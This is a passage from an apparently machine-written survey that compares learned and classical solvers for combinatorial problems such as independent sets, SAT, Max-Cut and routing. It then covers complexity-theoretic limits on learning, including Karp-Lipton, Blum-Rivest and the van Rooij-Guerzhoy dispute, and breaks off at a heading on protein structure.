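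Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, tested newer methods on independent sets in sparse and dense graphs. The classical solver was KaMIS, which shrinks the graph by simple rules and alternates greedy choices with local search. It ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours. Each learned method had an Nvidia A100 GPU (one method had several) for up to 96 hours, including training on 4,000 graphs from the same generator as the test graphs. The table gives the average size of the independent sets found in eight random graphs of each kind. The greedy algorithm and the learned methods kept the best of 20 attempts.

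| Method | 1,000 points, 10 links each | 1,000 points, 100 links each | 3,000 points, 30 links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaMIS (classical) | 316.1 | 66.6 | 493.1 |
| iSCO (random search on a GPU, no learning) | 315.6 | 66.5 | 491.6 |
| LwD (learned) | 311.3 | 63.9 | 473.3 |
| Greedy | 303.3 | 60.6 | 451.9 |
| LTFT (learned) | 297.0 | 60.9 | 449.0 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 303.9 | 55.4 | 413.4 |

On the largest of these graphs, LwD's independent sets were 4% smaller than KaMIS's, and DIFUSCO's were 16% smaller. The learned methods had the better hardware, and the test graphs matched their training graphs, so neither hardware nor unfamiliar instances can explain the gap. The learned methods also fell further behind as the graphs became denser. iSCO, the only GPU method that kept up with KaMIS, doesn't use learning.

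To find out why some learned methods did so poorly, Wu and colleagues converted each method's final set into a sequence of choices and compared it with the greedy algorithm's sequence. LTFT chose points in much the same way as the greedy algorithm, so it had mostly learned a simple rule that was already known. LTFT and LwD also never remove a point they have added, whereas KaMIS can undo a choice that blocks better ones. Applying local search to the learned methods' results improved them but did not close the gap.

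Almost every method, including the greedy algorithm, did equally well on real networks from Reddit and scientific collaborations. Because those graphs were too easy for differences between good and bad solvers to show, a test on them alone would have made the learned methods look as strong as KaMIS.

*Neural Ising Machines via Unrolling and Zeroth-Order Training* (Reifenstein and Leleu, 2026) gives a more convincing result in favour of learning, on Max-Cut. It builds on Ising machines, programs that imitate a physical system settling into a state of low energy. Each point has a value that the program updates thousands of times according to the influence of its neighbours. People normally design the update rule by hand, but Reifenstein and Leleu used a very small neural network for it. In one test, performance levelled off at about 50 parameters. To train the network, they made random changes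 to its parameters, ran the whole search with each change, and moved the parameters in the direction that gave better results.

One study compared a learned update rule with three hand-designed rules on five families of 800-point graphs from the G-set, a standard collection of Max-Cut problems. It measured how many updates each rule needed for a 99% chance of matching the best known cut. The learned rule needed between 1.7 and 4 times fewer updates than the best hand-designed rule on four families, but 24 times more on the fifth.

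This comparison is fairer than most because the researchers who designed the competing rules had also tuned them for each family, and a single update takes about the same amount of computation in every method. But the learned rule needs separate training for each family, and the comparison on these graphs included only other Ising machines. In a test of finding large independent sets, the learned rule's sets averaged 40.3 points, compared with 42.5 for Gurobi, a commercial exact solver. The test took Gurobi more than 14 hours and the learned rule 80 seconds.

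### Satisfiability and colouring

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi had asked for a benchmark made of really hard instances, and they published one with seven colleagues in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark uses random formulas with three or four terms per clause (3-SAT and 4-SAT) and random graphs to colour with three or five colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The instances range from easy to near the point where solutions disappear.

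Focused Metropolis search, the strongest classical method in the test, picks a random clause that the current assignment fails to satisfy and then a random variable in that clause. It flips the variable if doing so doesn't increase the number of unsatisfied clauses. If the flip would add $k$ unsatisfied clauses, the algorithm makes it with probability $\eta^k$, where $\eta$ is 0.37 for 3-SAT. It therefore accepts a flip that adds one unsatisfied clause 37% of the time and a flip that adds two 14% of the time, which lets it escape from assignments that no single flip can improve. Simulated annealing, another classical method in the test, also accepts some harmful changes, but less and less often as the run goes on.

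Both learned solvers were trained on formulas with up to 256 variables. The table shows what share of the solvable test formulas in that size range each method solved, and its average time for a 4-SAT formula with 1,024 variables. A formula counts as solvable if at least one method found a solution.

| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Seconds per large 4-SAT formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT (learned) | 84.5% | 47.5% | 24.9 |
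| QuerySAT (learned) | 92.4% | 66.6% | 322.5 |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 13.0 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 3.8 |

How learned solvers compare with classical algorithms depends heavily on the problem. QuerySAT comes within eight percentage points of the best classical method on 3-SAT, which most earlier papers on learned solvers used, but trails by almost 29 on 4-SAT. The gap widens with larger formulas. For very large 4-SAT formulas, solutions exist up to about 9.93 clauses per variable. Skenderi and colleagues estimate that focused Metropolis search finds them up to about 9.8, QuerySAT up to 9.1 and NeuroSAT up to 8.1 at most.

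Two of the benchmark's designers were the critics in the earlier dispute, but the test did not obviously disadvantage the networks. They ran more update rounds on larger formulas, which improved NeuroSAT's results considerably compared with a small fixed number. Many of the networks' failed assignments still satisfied almost every clause. When QuerySAT failed on a 4-SAT formula, it left only 0.27% of the clauses unsatisfied on average. The networks would look much better on a task like MAX-3SAT, where an almost perfect assignment is nearly as good as a perfect one.

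For colouring, the benchmark included a newer version of the network that Schuetz and colleagues proposed. It took 108 seconds on a GPU to process a graph with 1,024 points and five colours, because it has to train again for each graph. Focused Metropolis search took 0.02 seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Routing

Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, defend the networks against this criticism. They point out that greedy algorithms do best where good local choices add up to a good solution, whereas the length of a tour depends on the order of all its cities. If a network that uses no search and was trained without solved examples still beats a greedy algorithm, they argue, it must have learned something about the whole tour.

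Their network outputs a complete tour in one pass. They trained it on between 1.5 and 5 million maps with randomly placed cities and tested it on 1,000 new maps of the same kind at each size. The table gives the optimality gap and the average time per map.

| Method | 100 cities | 200 cities | 500 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde (exact) | 0%, 0.21 s | 0%, 1.18 s | 0%, 14.25 s |
| 2-opt (local search) | 12.1%, 1.29 s | 11.7%, 5.99 s | 11.3%, 44.65 s |
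| Nearest city next | 24.8%, 0.00004 s | 25.9%, 0.0001 s | 26.1%, 0.0006 s |
| Network | 5.6%, 0.0003 s | 9.2%, 0.001 s | 13.3%, 0.006 s |

The network clearly beats the nearest-city rule, which supports the claim that it has learned more than a local rule. It is much less clear that the network beats classical heuristics in general. 2-opt repeatedly replaces two links of a tour with two shorter ones. In this table it takes longer than Concorde takes to find the shortest tour and prove it optimal, which suggests a poor implementation. In the 1990s David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch found that a careful version of 2-opt came within about 5% of a lower bound on random maps of 100 cities or more. The network matches that at 100 cities but is far worse at 500. The study doesn't include Helsgaun's LKH heuristic, the standard choice for finding good tours without proving them optimal.

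The times also come from different hardware. The network processed 512 maps at once on an A100 GPU, while the classical heuristics ran on an ordinary processor. A company that needs tours for thousands of small maps at once could benefit from the network's speed, but one with a single map could use Concorde to solve it exactly in a fifth of a second.

Random maps may be an unfair test for a learned solver, because they contain little to learn. A haulier, by contrast, serves many of the same customers every week. To imitate this, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, drew training and test instances of 100 locations each from a fixed pool of 200 to 10,000 locations. They compared four learned solvers with LKH on the travelling salesman problem. On vehicle routing, the main competitor was the hybrid genetic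 search from Afifi's energy study. All solvers had the same time limits of 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per instance, and each test set contained 128 instances.

Even with this advantage, the learned solvers rarely won. On the travelling salesman problem, they beat LKH in only one of 84 combinations of solver, test set and time limit, by 0.01%. The best of them was often very close, though, with tours about 0.1% longer than LKH's when the pool had 10,000 locations. On vehicle routing, hybrid genetic search stayed ahead on six of the seven test sets. With a 50-second limit, the best learned solver's routes on those six were 1.2% to 2.3% longer.

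On the seventh set, which mixes clustered and scattered customers, one learned solver found routes 4.2% shorter than those hybrid genetic search found in 50 seconds. An improvement that large needs checking. LKH, which works quite differently, came within 0.2% of hybrid genetic search on the same set. When two good heuristics agree so closely on instances with only 100 customers, both are usually near the optimum. In Afifi's tests, hybrid genetic search matched the best known routes at that size within ten seconds. The learned solver may therefore have been run with slightly different constraints, such as a different limit on the number of vehicles.

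Thyssens and colleagues also tested whether training on a company's own locations helps. They trained three of the solvers either on instances from the fixed pool or on new random locations from the same general distribution, then tested both versions on the pool. Training on the pool gave shorter routes in only 13 of 24 comparisons, so such training is not enough by itself to make a learned solver competitive.

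Much larger differences appear when the instances don't resemble the training data. *FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 learned solvers on eight problems, including routing, scheduling, independent sets and warehouse placement. The networks trained on artificial instances, while the test instances came from competitions and public collections. Every solver had one processor core and an hour per instance, and the networks also had a GPU.

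One of the networks, LEHD, had a gap of 0.72% on the usual random maps. On 29 older benchmark maps with 1,002 to 18,512 cities, its gap was 10%, compared with 0.03% for LKH. On a harder set with up to 10 million cities, its gap was 77%, partly because this benchmark counts a missing or invalid solution as a gap of 100%. LEHD runs its network once for every city it adds, so it could not finish a tour of 10 million cities within the hour. On four of the eight problems, some networks ran out of memory.

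Feng and colleagues also tested whether neural networks depend on geometry by training two of them to predict the junctions in the shortest tree connecting a given set of points. The one trained on points in a plane learned quickly, while the one trained on graphs without a geometric layout made no progress. On a map, nearby points are usually connected, so a neural network can predict much of the solution from each point's surroundings. Good results on maps may therefore be weak evidence of how well neural networks will do on scheduling or other problems without such a layout.

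### Choosing a solver instead of replacing it

Kang's auction study compares these two uses of learning directly. On a standard generator of auctions with 100 items and 500 bids, the best network took 2.4 milliseconds to find allocations that lost 45% of the possible value. Gurobi, given a nominal limit of 10 milliseconds, took 32 and lost 20%. After 0.7 seconds it lost almost nothing. The network was therefore useful as a replacement for an exact solver only to someone who could not wait 32 milliseconds.

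Choosing between methods worked much better than using either one alone. On an even mixture of ordinary auctions and auctions that trap the greedy rule, it lost 0.5%, as reported earlier, compared with 8.7% for the greedy rule alone and 9.6% for the specialised network alone. Perfect choices would still have lost 0.45%.

The slower solver in that test was a neural network, but the result doesn't show that a network was the right choice. Gurobi had supplied the optimal solutions for training, so it could evidently solve auctions of this kind. Sending the suspected traps to Gurobi would give a proven optimum on each, without a specialised network to solve them. Kang suggests combining the selector with an exact solver as future work.

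### Heuristics written by language models

FunSearch, published in December 2023 by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, made heuristics written by language models well known. It works much like EoH-S, the later method described above, but looks for a single best function instead of a set. Among other results, it produced a rule for online bin packing that used fewer bins than the best-fit heuristic on the instances in the study.

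That rule's original gain came largely from fitting one type of instance. Liu and colleagues, who developed EoH-S, tested the published rule on nine new sets of instances. It did worse than best fit on eight of them and better only on the set with 10,000 items and bins of capacity 200. With 1,000 items and capacity 500, it used 62% more bins than the lower bound, while best fit used 1.2% more. When Liu and colleagues reran FunSearch on their own, more varied training instances, the new rule no longer failed so badly, but it was hardly better than best fit.

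EoH-S reduces this problem in bin packing with its ten complementary rules, but it is much less competitive in routing. Its tours of random maps were 4% longer than LKH's with 50 cities and 11% longer with 500. On standard vehicle routing benchmarks, its routes were between 17% and 43% longer than LKH's. These figures use the best result from the ten rules on each instance. Each rule builds a route one stop at a time without changing earlier stops, whereas LKH repeatedly improves a complete tour. The travelling salesman results are quite good for such simple rules, and the search that produced the rules took less than two hours on a desktop computer.

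The language-model systems in FrontierCO could write a whole solver, including local search. Their average gaps across all eight problems ranged from 13% to 20%, again counting missing or invalid solutions as 100%. They also produced the benchmark's only wins over the best classical solvers. One system, Self-Refine, beat KaMIS on the easier independent-set instances. Its program shrinks the graph, then solves the remaining graph exactly if it is small and improves a solution by local search if it is larger. These are all established techniques, and KaMIS uses some of them.

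The other success was on vehicle routing with 3,000 to 30,000 customers, where a program from FunSearch matched or slightly beat hybrid genetic search. However, hybrid genetic search is a weaker baseline at this scale, because its developers calibrated it for up to about 1,000 customers and advise against using it on very large instances without changes. A better comparison would include a classical heuristic designed for these larger instances.

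The same systems did badly on the travelling salesman problem, although it is closely related to vehicle routing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the language models had learned many heuristics but could not reliably identify which would work best, so the quality of a program depended partly on luck.

The clearest practical success comes from AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch that Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in May 2025. Google's data centres constantly assign computing jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory while it still has free processor cores wastes those cores. AlphaEvolve found a short scoring rule for this decision. If a job needs a fraction $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a fraction $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

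$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and the job prefers machines with higher scores. Suppose that a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has $c = m = 0.5$ and scores −3. One with 8 cores and 128 GB free has $m = 0.125$ and scores about −4.9. The rule favours the first machine, which keeps equal shares of both resources free. On the second machine, the job would use up half the free cores and leave most of the memory without cores to go with it.

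Google tested AlphaEvolve's rule in a simulator on past workloads and then put it into use. By the time of the announcement, the rule had been running for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. The baseline was the rule Google's engineers had been using, rather than a textbook method. Google also tried deep reinforcement learning but preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better and was easier to understand and debug. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because it depends on Google's workloads.

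FrontierCO and EoH-S used language models from 2025 or earlier. Feng and colleagues observed that the models' programs mostly recombined familiar methods such as simulated annealing, and that the models did not yet invent new kinds of algorithm. This is no longer true of the strongest models, which in autumn 2026 produced new algorithms with proofs, including those for 3-SAT and linear programming described earlier. The 3-SAT algorithms, however, have no practical use.

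### Weak baselines and real gains

Of these methods, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule and the learned update rule for Max-Cut have the best evidence of beating a strong competitor. Self-Refine's program for independent sets has similar evidence, but only on the easier instances. The networks that output a whole tour, independent set or truth assignment have not reliably beaten strong competitors, and when they appeared to win, it was usually because the baseline was weak.

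Feng and colleagues removed the network from two learned solvers to show how the baseline affects the comparison. On the easier travelling salesman set, 2-opt alone had a gap of 20.1%. Adding a network that predicts which links belong to the best tour reduced this to 4.2%, but LKH, which uses no learning, had a gap of 0.03%. On warehouse placement, the exact solver SCIP had a gap of 6.5% after an hour. Adding a network to choose its branching variables reduced this to 3.2%, but Gurobi solved the instances exactly. In both cases, switching to a better classical solver would have helped more than adding the network. These tests don't show how much a network would add to LKH or Gurobi, where there is far less left to improve.

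Unequal hardware mostly helped the learned solvers. In the tests by Wu, Feng and their colleagues, the networks ran on GPUs while the classical solvers had one processor thread or core, which makes the networks' losses more convincing. Hardware matters more for claims about speed. Much of the speed advantage that Min and Gomes report over slower heuristics comes from processing hundreds of maps in parallel, and a classical heuristic could also process many maps at once.

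The successful Max-Cut and data-centre rules are both small, guide a larger procedure that was already good, and suit one narrow family of instances. A general-purpose heuristic has to work on every family, so a rule that gives up this generality can do somewhat better than even a strong competitor. The published bin-packing rule from FunSearch shows the drawback of specialising too far.

Learning also has better prospects where no strong classical solver exists. Schutz and colleagues note that solvers trained by reinforcement learning still lag behind traditional ones on well-studied problems, with few exceptions. They see a stronger case for learning in tasks such as designing networks that stay connected when parts of them fail, where learned solvers have given much better results than simple heuristics. Those heuristics have had far less development than LKH or KaMIS, so part of the learned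 solvers' lead could disappear if people worked on classical methods for these problems as long as they have on methods for finding tours.

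## Why learning does not remove computational hardness

A learned solver that performs worse than LKH today might outperform it after better training. But if standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, no amount of training will produce a network of practical size that solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. Training itself can also be difficult, because correct examples are hard to produce or because a model that fits them is hard to find. Learned predictors can still work well on the instances that arise in practice, as they do in predicting protein structures.

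### A trained network as a circuit

After training fixes a network's weights, each run of the network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and comparisons on numbers with a limited number of bits. A computer chip carries out these operations with gates that compute "and", "or" and "not". Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a running total takes roughly 2,000 gates, so a network with a million weights, each used once, corresponds to about two billion gates. An arrangement of such gates without loops is a Boolean circuit. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a solver for all sizes is a family of circuits, one for each length.

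P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that a family of circuits, one for each input length, can solve if the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The definition doesn't restrict how the circuits are found, so it allows unlimited training. P/poly even contains some undecidable problems, because each circuit can have the answer for its input length built in, even if no algorithm can calculate those answers for every length.

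If networks of polynomial size could decide satisfiability for every formula, all of NP would be in P/poly, because every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse, which is implausible.

The polynomial hierarchy classifies questions by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. "Is there a tour shorter than 5,000 km?" has one "there is" and belongs to NP. "For every way of closing five roads, is there still a tour shorter than 5,000 km?" is on the second level, and each further alternation adds a level. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that are not in the levels below. A collapse to the second level would mean that any question on the tenth level could be rewritten as one on the second.

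Karp and Lipton's argument reverses the order of the quantifiers in the road question. Let $x$ be a set of closed roads, $y$ a tour, and $R(x,y)$ the statement that $y$ avoids the closed roads and is short enough.

For a given $x$, whether a suitable tour exists is an NP question, so a circuit for satisfiability can answer it. The same circuit can also find the tour. Translate the question into a formula, set the first variable to true and ask whether the rest can still be satisfied. If so, keep that value, and otherwise choose false. Repeating this for each variable gives a satisfying assignment, which describes a tour. All these steps together form one larger circuit $C$, still of polynomial size, that produces a tour $C(x)$ whenever one exists. Therefore

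$$\forall x\, \exists y\; R(x,y) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \exists C\, \forall x\; R(x, C(x))$$

If every closure leaves a short tour, the circuit just described satisfies the right-hand side. If some closure leaves none, no circuit can produce one, and $R$ rejects any incorrect output, so the right-hand side is false. This exchange turns a question of the form "for every, there is" into one of the form "there is, for every". In a longer question, it puts two quantifiers of the same kind next to each other, and they merge into one. Repeating the exchange reduces any number of alternations to two.

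Running the model for more steps does not avoid the result if the number of steps is polynomial, because one can copy the network once per step and join the copies into a larger circuit. Random sampling does not help either, since Leonard Adleman showed in 1978 that polynomial-size circuits can replace randomised polynomial-time algorithms. The same limit applies to approximate answers where approximation is NP-hard, as it is in MAX-3SAT for any guarantee above 7/8.

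Like NP-hardness, the theorem limits only solvers that must handle every instance of every size. It also depends on the unproven assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly. Proving this would imply P ≠ NP, since P/poly contains P. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle P versus NP in which AI agents produced 457 computer-checked lemmas in about twenty hours but came no closer to an answer.

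The proofs of VP ≠ VNP from November 2026 set an unconditional limit on networks whose units only add and multiply. They concern the permanent of a table of numbers. For two rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ the permanent is $ad + bc$, and for $n$ rows it is a sum of $n!$ products. According to Aaronson, Anthropic's proof shows that calculating it takes at least $\exp(\Omega(\log^{4/3} n))$ additions and multiplications, where $\Omega$ hides a constant factor. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, so no polynomial-size network of this kind computes the permanent exactly for every table. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary networks, which also compare numbers.

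### Correct examples that nobody can generate quickly

Training a network to predict whether a formula is satisfiable usually requires millions of formulas with correct answers. An exact solver can take exponential time on each, so researchers often use a program that constructs the formula and its answer together. The program might choose an assignment and then write only clauses that the assignment satisfies, or start from a small contradictory set of clauses and add more.

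*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) proves that no polynomial-time program for generating labelled training examples can produce every instance of an NP-hard problem with its correct answer, unless NP = coNP. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. If NP equalled coNP, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that no assignment satisfies it. Most theorists doubt that NP = coNP, but nobody has disproved it, and a disproof would also prove P ≠ NP.

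Suppose the generator outputs a formula labelled "unsatisfiable". Anyone who knows the coin tosses it used can rerun it with the same tosses and confirm that it outputs the same formula and label. Since the generator always labels correctly, this run is a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, each would have a short proof, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP ≠ coNP, some unsatisfiable formulas never appear in the training data, however many examples the generator produces.

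The labelled instances that an efficient generator produces form an easier problem, because both their "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs. For example, Yehuda and colleagues consider a generator for the clique problem that produces only networks that can be drawn without crossing links. Such a network never contains five nodes that are all linked to one another, so a fast algorithm can solve every instance. They also constructed an artificial NP-hard problem for which the first bit of the input reveals the answer to nearly every instance, whichever efficient generator is used.

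An easier problem can still be hard, however. For example, a program can multiply two large primes to create a problem: determine whether the product has a factor below a given number. The program can compute the answer from the primes, but no published algorithm for ordinary computers can find it in polynomial time from the product alone. The theorem also doesn't establish how many instances a generator misses, or whether they arise in practice.

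Yehuda and colleagues showed the practical danger by training a network to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another, which is an NP-complete problem. They labelled a small set of query pairs with an exact solver, then rewrote each pair 99 times in ways that preserved the answer. After training on 15 million examples, the network correctly classified 94.2% of 500,000 new pairs made by the same procedure.

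The network did worse on the complete set of 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions, although answering "no" every time would have scored above 90%. It was even less accurate on larger pairs, with ten and eight conditions. But the two-condition pairs were easy enough for an exact solver to label all of them, so NP-hardness cannot explain the network's errors on them. The errors more likely came from the rewriting, which left patterns that the network could exploit. A test set made in the same way could not reveal this problem.

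Yehuda and colleagues and Schutz and colleagues both point out that the theorem does not apply to reinforcement learning, which needs no labels. A program can generate random formulas without knowing whether they are satisfiable, let the model propose assignments and reward it for each satisfied clause. Other training methods without labels have the same advantage. Skenderi and colleagues trained the satisfiability network NeuroSAT with and without labels, and the version trained without labels found far more solutions.

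Training without labels removes the limit on data but not the limit on circuits. It also works better for finding solutions than for showing that none exist. If the model fails to satisfy a formula, the formula may be unsatisfiable or the model may have missed a solution, and the reward does not show which.

### Finding weights that fit

Even with enough correct examples, training still requires finding weights that fit them. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights make a network of only three nodes classify every training example correctly. In their network, two hidden nodes each compute a weighted sum of the inputs and answer "yes" if it exceeds a threshold, and an output node combines their answers.

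Their reduction starts from a splitting problem. A manager wants to divide staff between two shifts so that no listed group all works the same shift, which is NP-complete when the groups have three members. Each person becomes one input of the network, and the training examples are as follows:

- all inputs 0, labelled "yes"
- for each person, that input 1 and the rest 0, labelled "no"
- for each listed group, its members' inputs 1 and the rest 0, labelled "yes"

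Suppose the output node outputs "yes" only if both hidden nodes do. Then at least one hidden node must reject each person's example, and that node gives the person's shift. If one node rejected the example of every member of a group, each member's weight would have to be negative enough to bring the sum down to the threshold, because the node accepts the all-zero example. Adding these weights together would lower the sum further, so the node would also reject the group's example, which is labelled "yes". Weights that fit all the examples therefore give a valid division into shifts.

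Conversely, a valid division gives weights that fit the examples. With three people and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, persons 1 and 3 can share a shift. The hidden nodes can then have weights (−1, 3, −1) and (3, −1, 3), both with threshold −½, which classify all six examples correctly. If {1, 3} is also a group, no valid division exists and no weights fit. Blum and Rivest added further examples to handle output nodes that combine the hidden nodes' outputs differently.

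The problem was hard because the network had to be so small, and a third hidden node removes the difficulty. Each person gets a node with weight −1 on that person's input, +1 on the others and threshold −½. Each node rejects its own person's example and accepts every group of two or more, so the weights fit whatever the groups are. The same construction works for more people, with one node each, and requires no search.

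Larger networks do not avoid another kind of hardness, which Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant derived from cryptography in 1989. In a public-key cipher such as RSA, anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. A toy version cubes the message and keeps the remainder after division by 33. The message 5 becomes 26, because 125 = 3 × 33 + 26, and the message 8 becomes 17. Suppose a model is trained to predict from the encrypted number whether the message was odd. Anyone can quickly produce millions of correctly labelled examples, such as (26, odd) and (17, even), by encrypting messages they choose.

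A small circuit with the secret key built in can perfectly predict the last bit of an RSA-encrypted message. Kearns and Valiant arranged the examples so that even a neural network with a fixed number of layers could do this. But a polynomial-time learning method that found any predictor slightly better than chance would break RSA, because cryptographers had already shown how to recover the whole message from such guesses. So if RSA is secure, no polynomial-time method can learn every function that small networks can compute, even if it has unlimited correctly labelled data and may use a much larger network.

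Deriving the same conclusion from NP-hardness is difficult. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) cites a formal barrier that Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao found in 2008 to proving such results from RP ≠ NP, the assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. The paper proves a weaker kind of hardness, in which limiting computing time can increase the number of examples a learner needs. With unlimited computing time, that number depends on the VC dimension of the set of possible rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If RP ≠ NP, there is a set of rules for which no polynomial-time learner can succeed with a number of examples that depends only on this dimension.

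#### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether RSA is among them. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA with 2,048-bit keys, a standard size. Kearns and Valiant's conclusion would lose its support from RSA only if someone found a polynomial-time attack. A faster attack that still takes more than polynomial time would weaken real keys but leave the theorem's assumption intact.

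Other evidence that learning is hard does not depend on RSA. In 2006 Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov studied networks like Blum and Rivest's, which output "yes" only if all hidden nodes do, but in which the number of hidden nodes grows as a small power of the number of inputs. They showed that learning these networks is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Related lattice problems underlie most of the new American post-quantum standards. The two companies say their findings do not affect these standards.

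In June, Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) stated that AI was bringing most of the benefits of P = NP while cryptographic codes remained unbreakable. The December findings cast some doubt on whether those codes are unbreakable.

#### Why gradient descent often works

Gradient descent, the usual training method, improves the weights in small steps and is not guaranteed to find the best ones. It often succeeds because developers use networks far larger than the data requires, which means that many settings of the weights work. Developers also accept a small error, whereas Blum and Rivest required a perfect fit.

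A network that fits its training data may still predict poorly on new data. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that standard image networks could fit photographs with completely random labels, which are no help in predicting the labels of new photographs. Good predictions also require a pattern in the data that the network can learn easily. In photographs, nearby pixels form edges and edges form objects, which suits networks that combine neighbouring pixels first.

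Gradient descent can fail on a simple rule that lacks this kind of structure. Suppose the label says whether an odd number of 30 particular bits, out of 60, are 1. Solving a system of linear equations identifies the 30 bits from a few dozen more than 60 examples. But a guess with 29 of the 30 bits right predicts only half the labels correctly, no better than a completely wrong guess. The gradient therefore gives almost no information about which bits matter, and there are about $10^{17}$ sets of 30 bits to try.

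### Can a hardness proof rule out human-like AI?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, apply this kind of reasoning to the whole of human behaviour. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and the behaviours that humans show in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, present or future. She has to find a program, no longer than a given limit $K$, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, chance is 5%, and she needs to beat that only by a margin that does not shrink too fast as situations become more complex. She doesn't even have to succeed every time.

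van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is intractable by a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its input is a source of examples, each a string of bits with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit. Either some efficient program within the limit predicts every label, or no program within the limit does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is NP-hard.

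If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. We would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them clearly beat chance, we would conclude that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. So no such method exists unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

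van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it is false to call human-level AI inevitable in the near future. Any system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" that behaves unlike a human in exponentially many situations, even if it looks convincing in casual tests. Because they made the engineer's conditions so favourable, they regard the result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task.

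*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the meaning of $\mathcal{D}$ changes during the proof. At the start it is the distribution of human behaviour. But the reduction runs the learning method on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on those distributions. If the method has to work on every such distribution, the proof is sound, but it shows only that some easily computed functions cannot be learned efficiently, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

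Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done this well since 2012. The same kind of substitution would also show that no model can learn the simple task of telling whether a picture is mostly dark or mostly light.

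One possible repair is to point out that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose results are very hard to predict from examples, so human behaviour would contain unlearnable parts. Guerzhoy replies that people have limited working memory and do long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. Without them, the task can become impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a model has to predict messages encrypted with a random key it never sees.

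The reduction is undisputed, but Guerzhoy is right to object to the step from arbitrary distributions to the human one. Showing that a learner must fail on *some* distribution does not show that it fails on the human one, just as the NP-completeness of satisfiability does not make a particular formula hard. The proof assumes favourable conditions, but it also makes the task harder by demanding success on every distribution, so those conditions do not make the result a lower bound. The limit $K$ also means that, as with Blum and Rivest's three nodes, the proof does not cover a learner that may use a much larger program than the smallest one that works.

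Existing systems also count against the strong conclusion. Choosing the next word of a text is a human behaviour, and language models predict that word far better than random guessing, which with a vocabulary of 50,000 words is right once in 50,000 attempts on average. This doesn't show that learning can reproduce all human behaviour, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it can. Whether it can depends on the structure of human behaviour, which nobody has described precisely enough for a proof in either direction. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) returns to the argument that AI systems make poor theories of the mind. That argument can be made without the theorem, because a system can predict behaviour well without explaining it.

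### Protein structure

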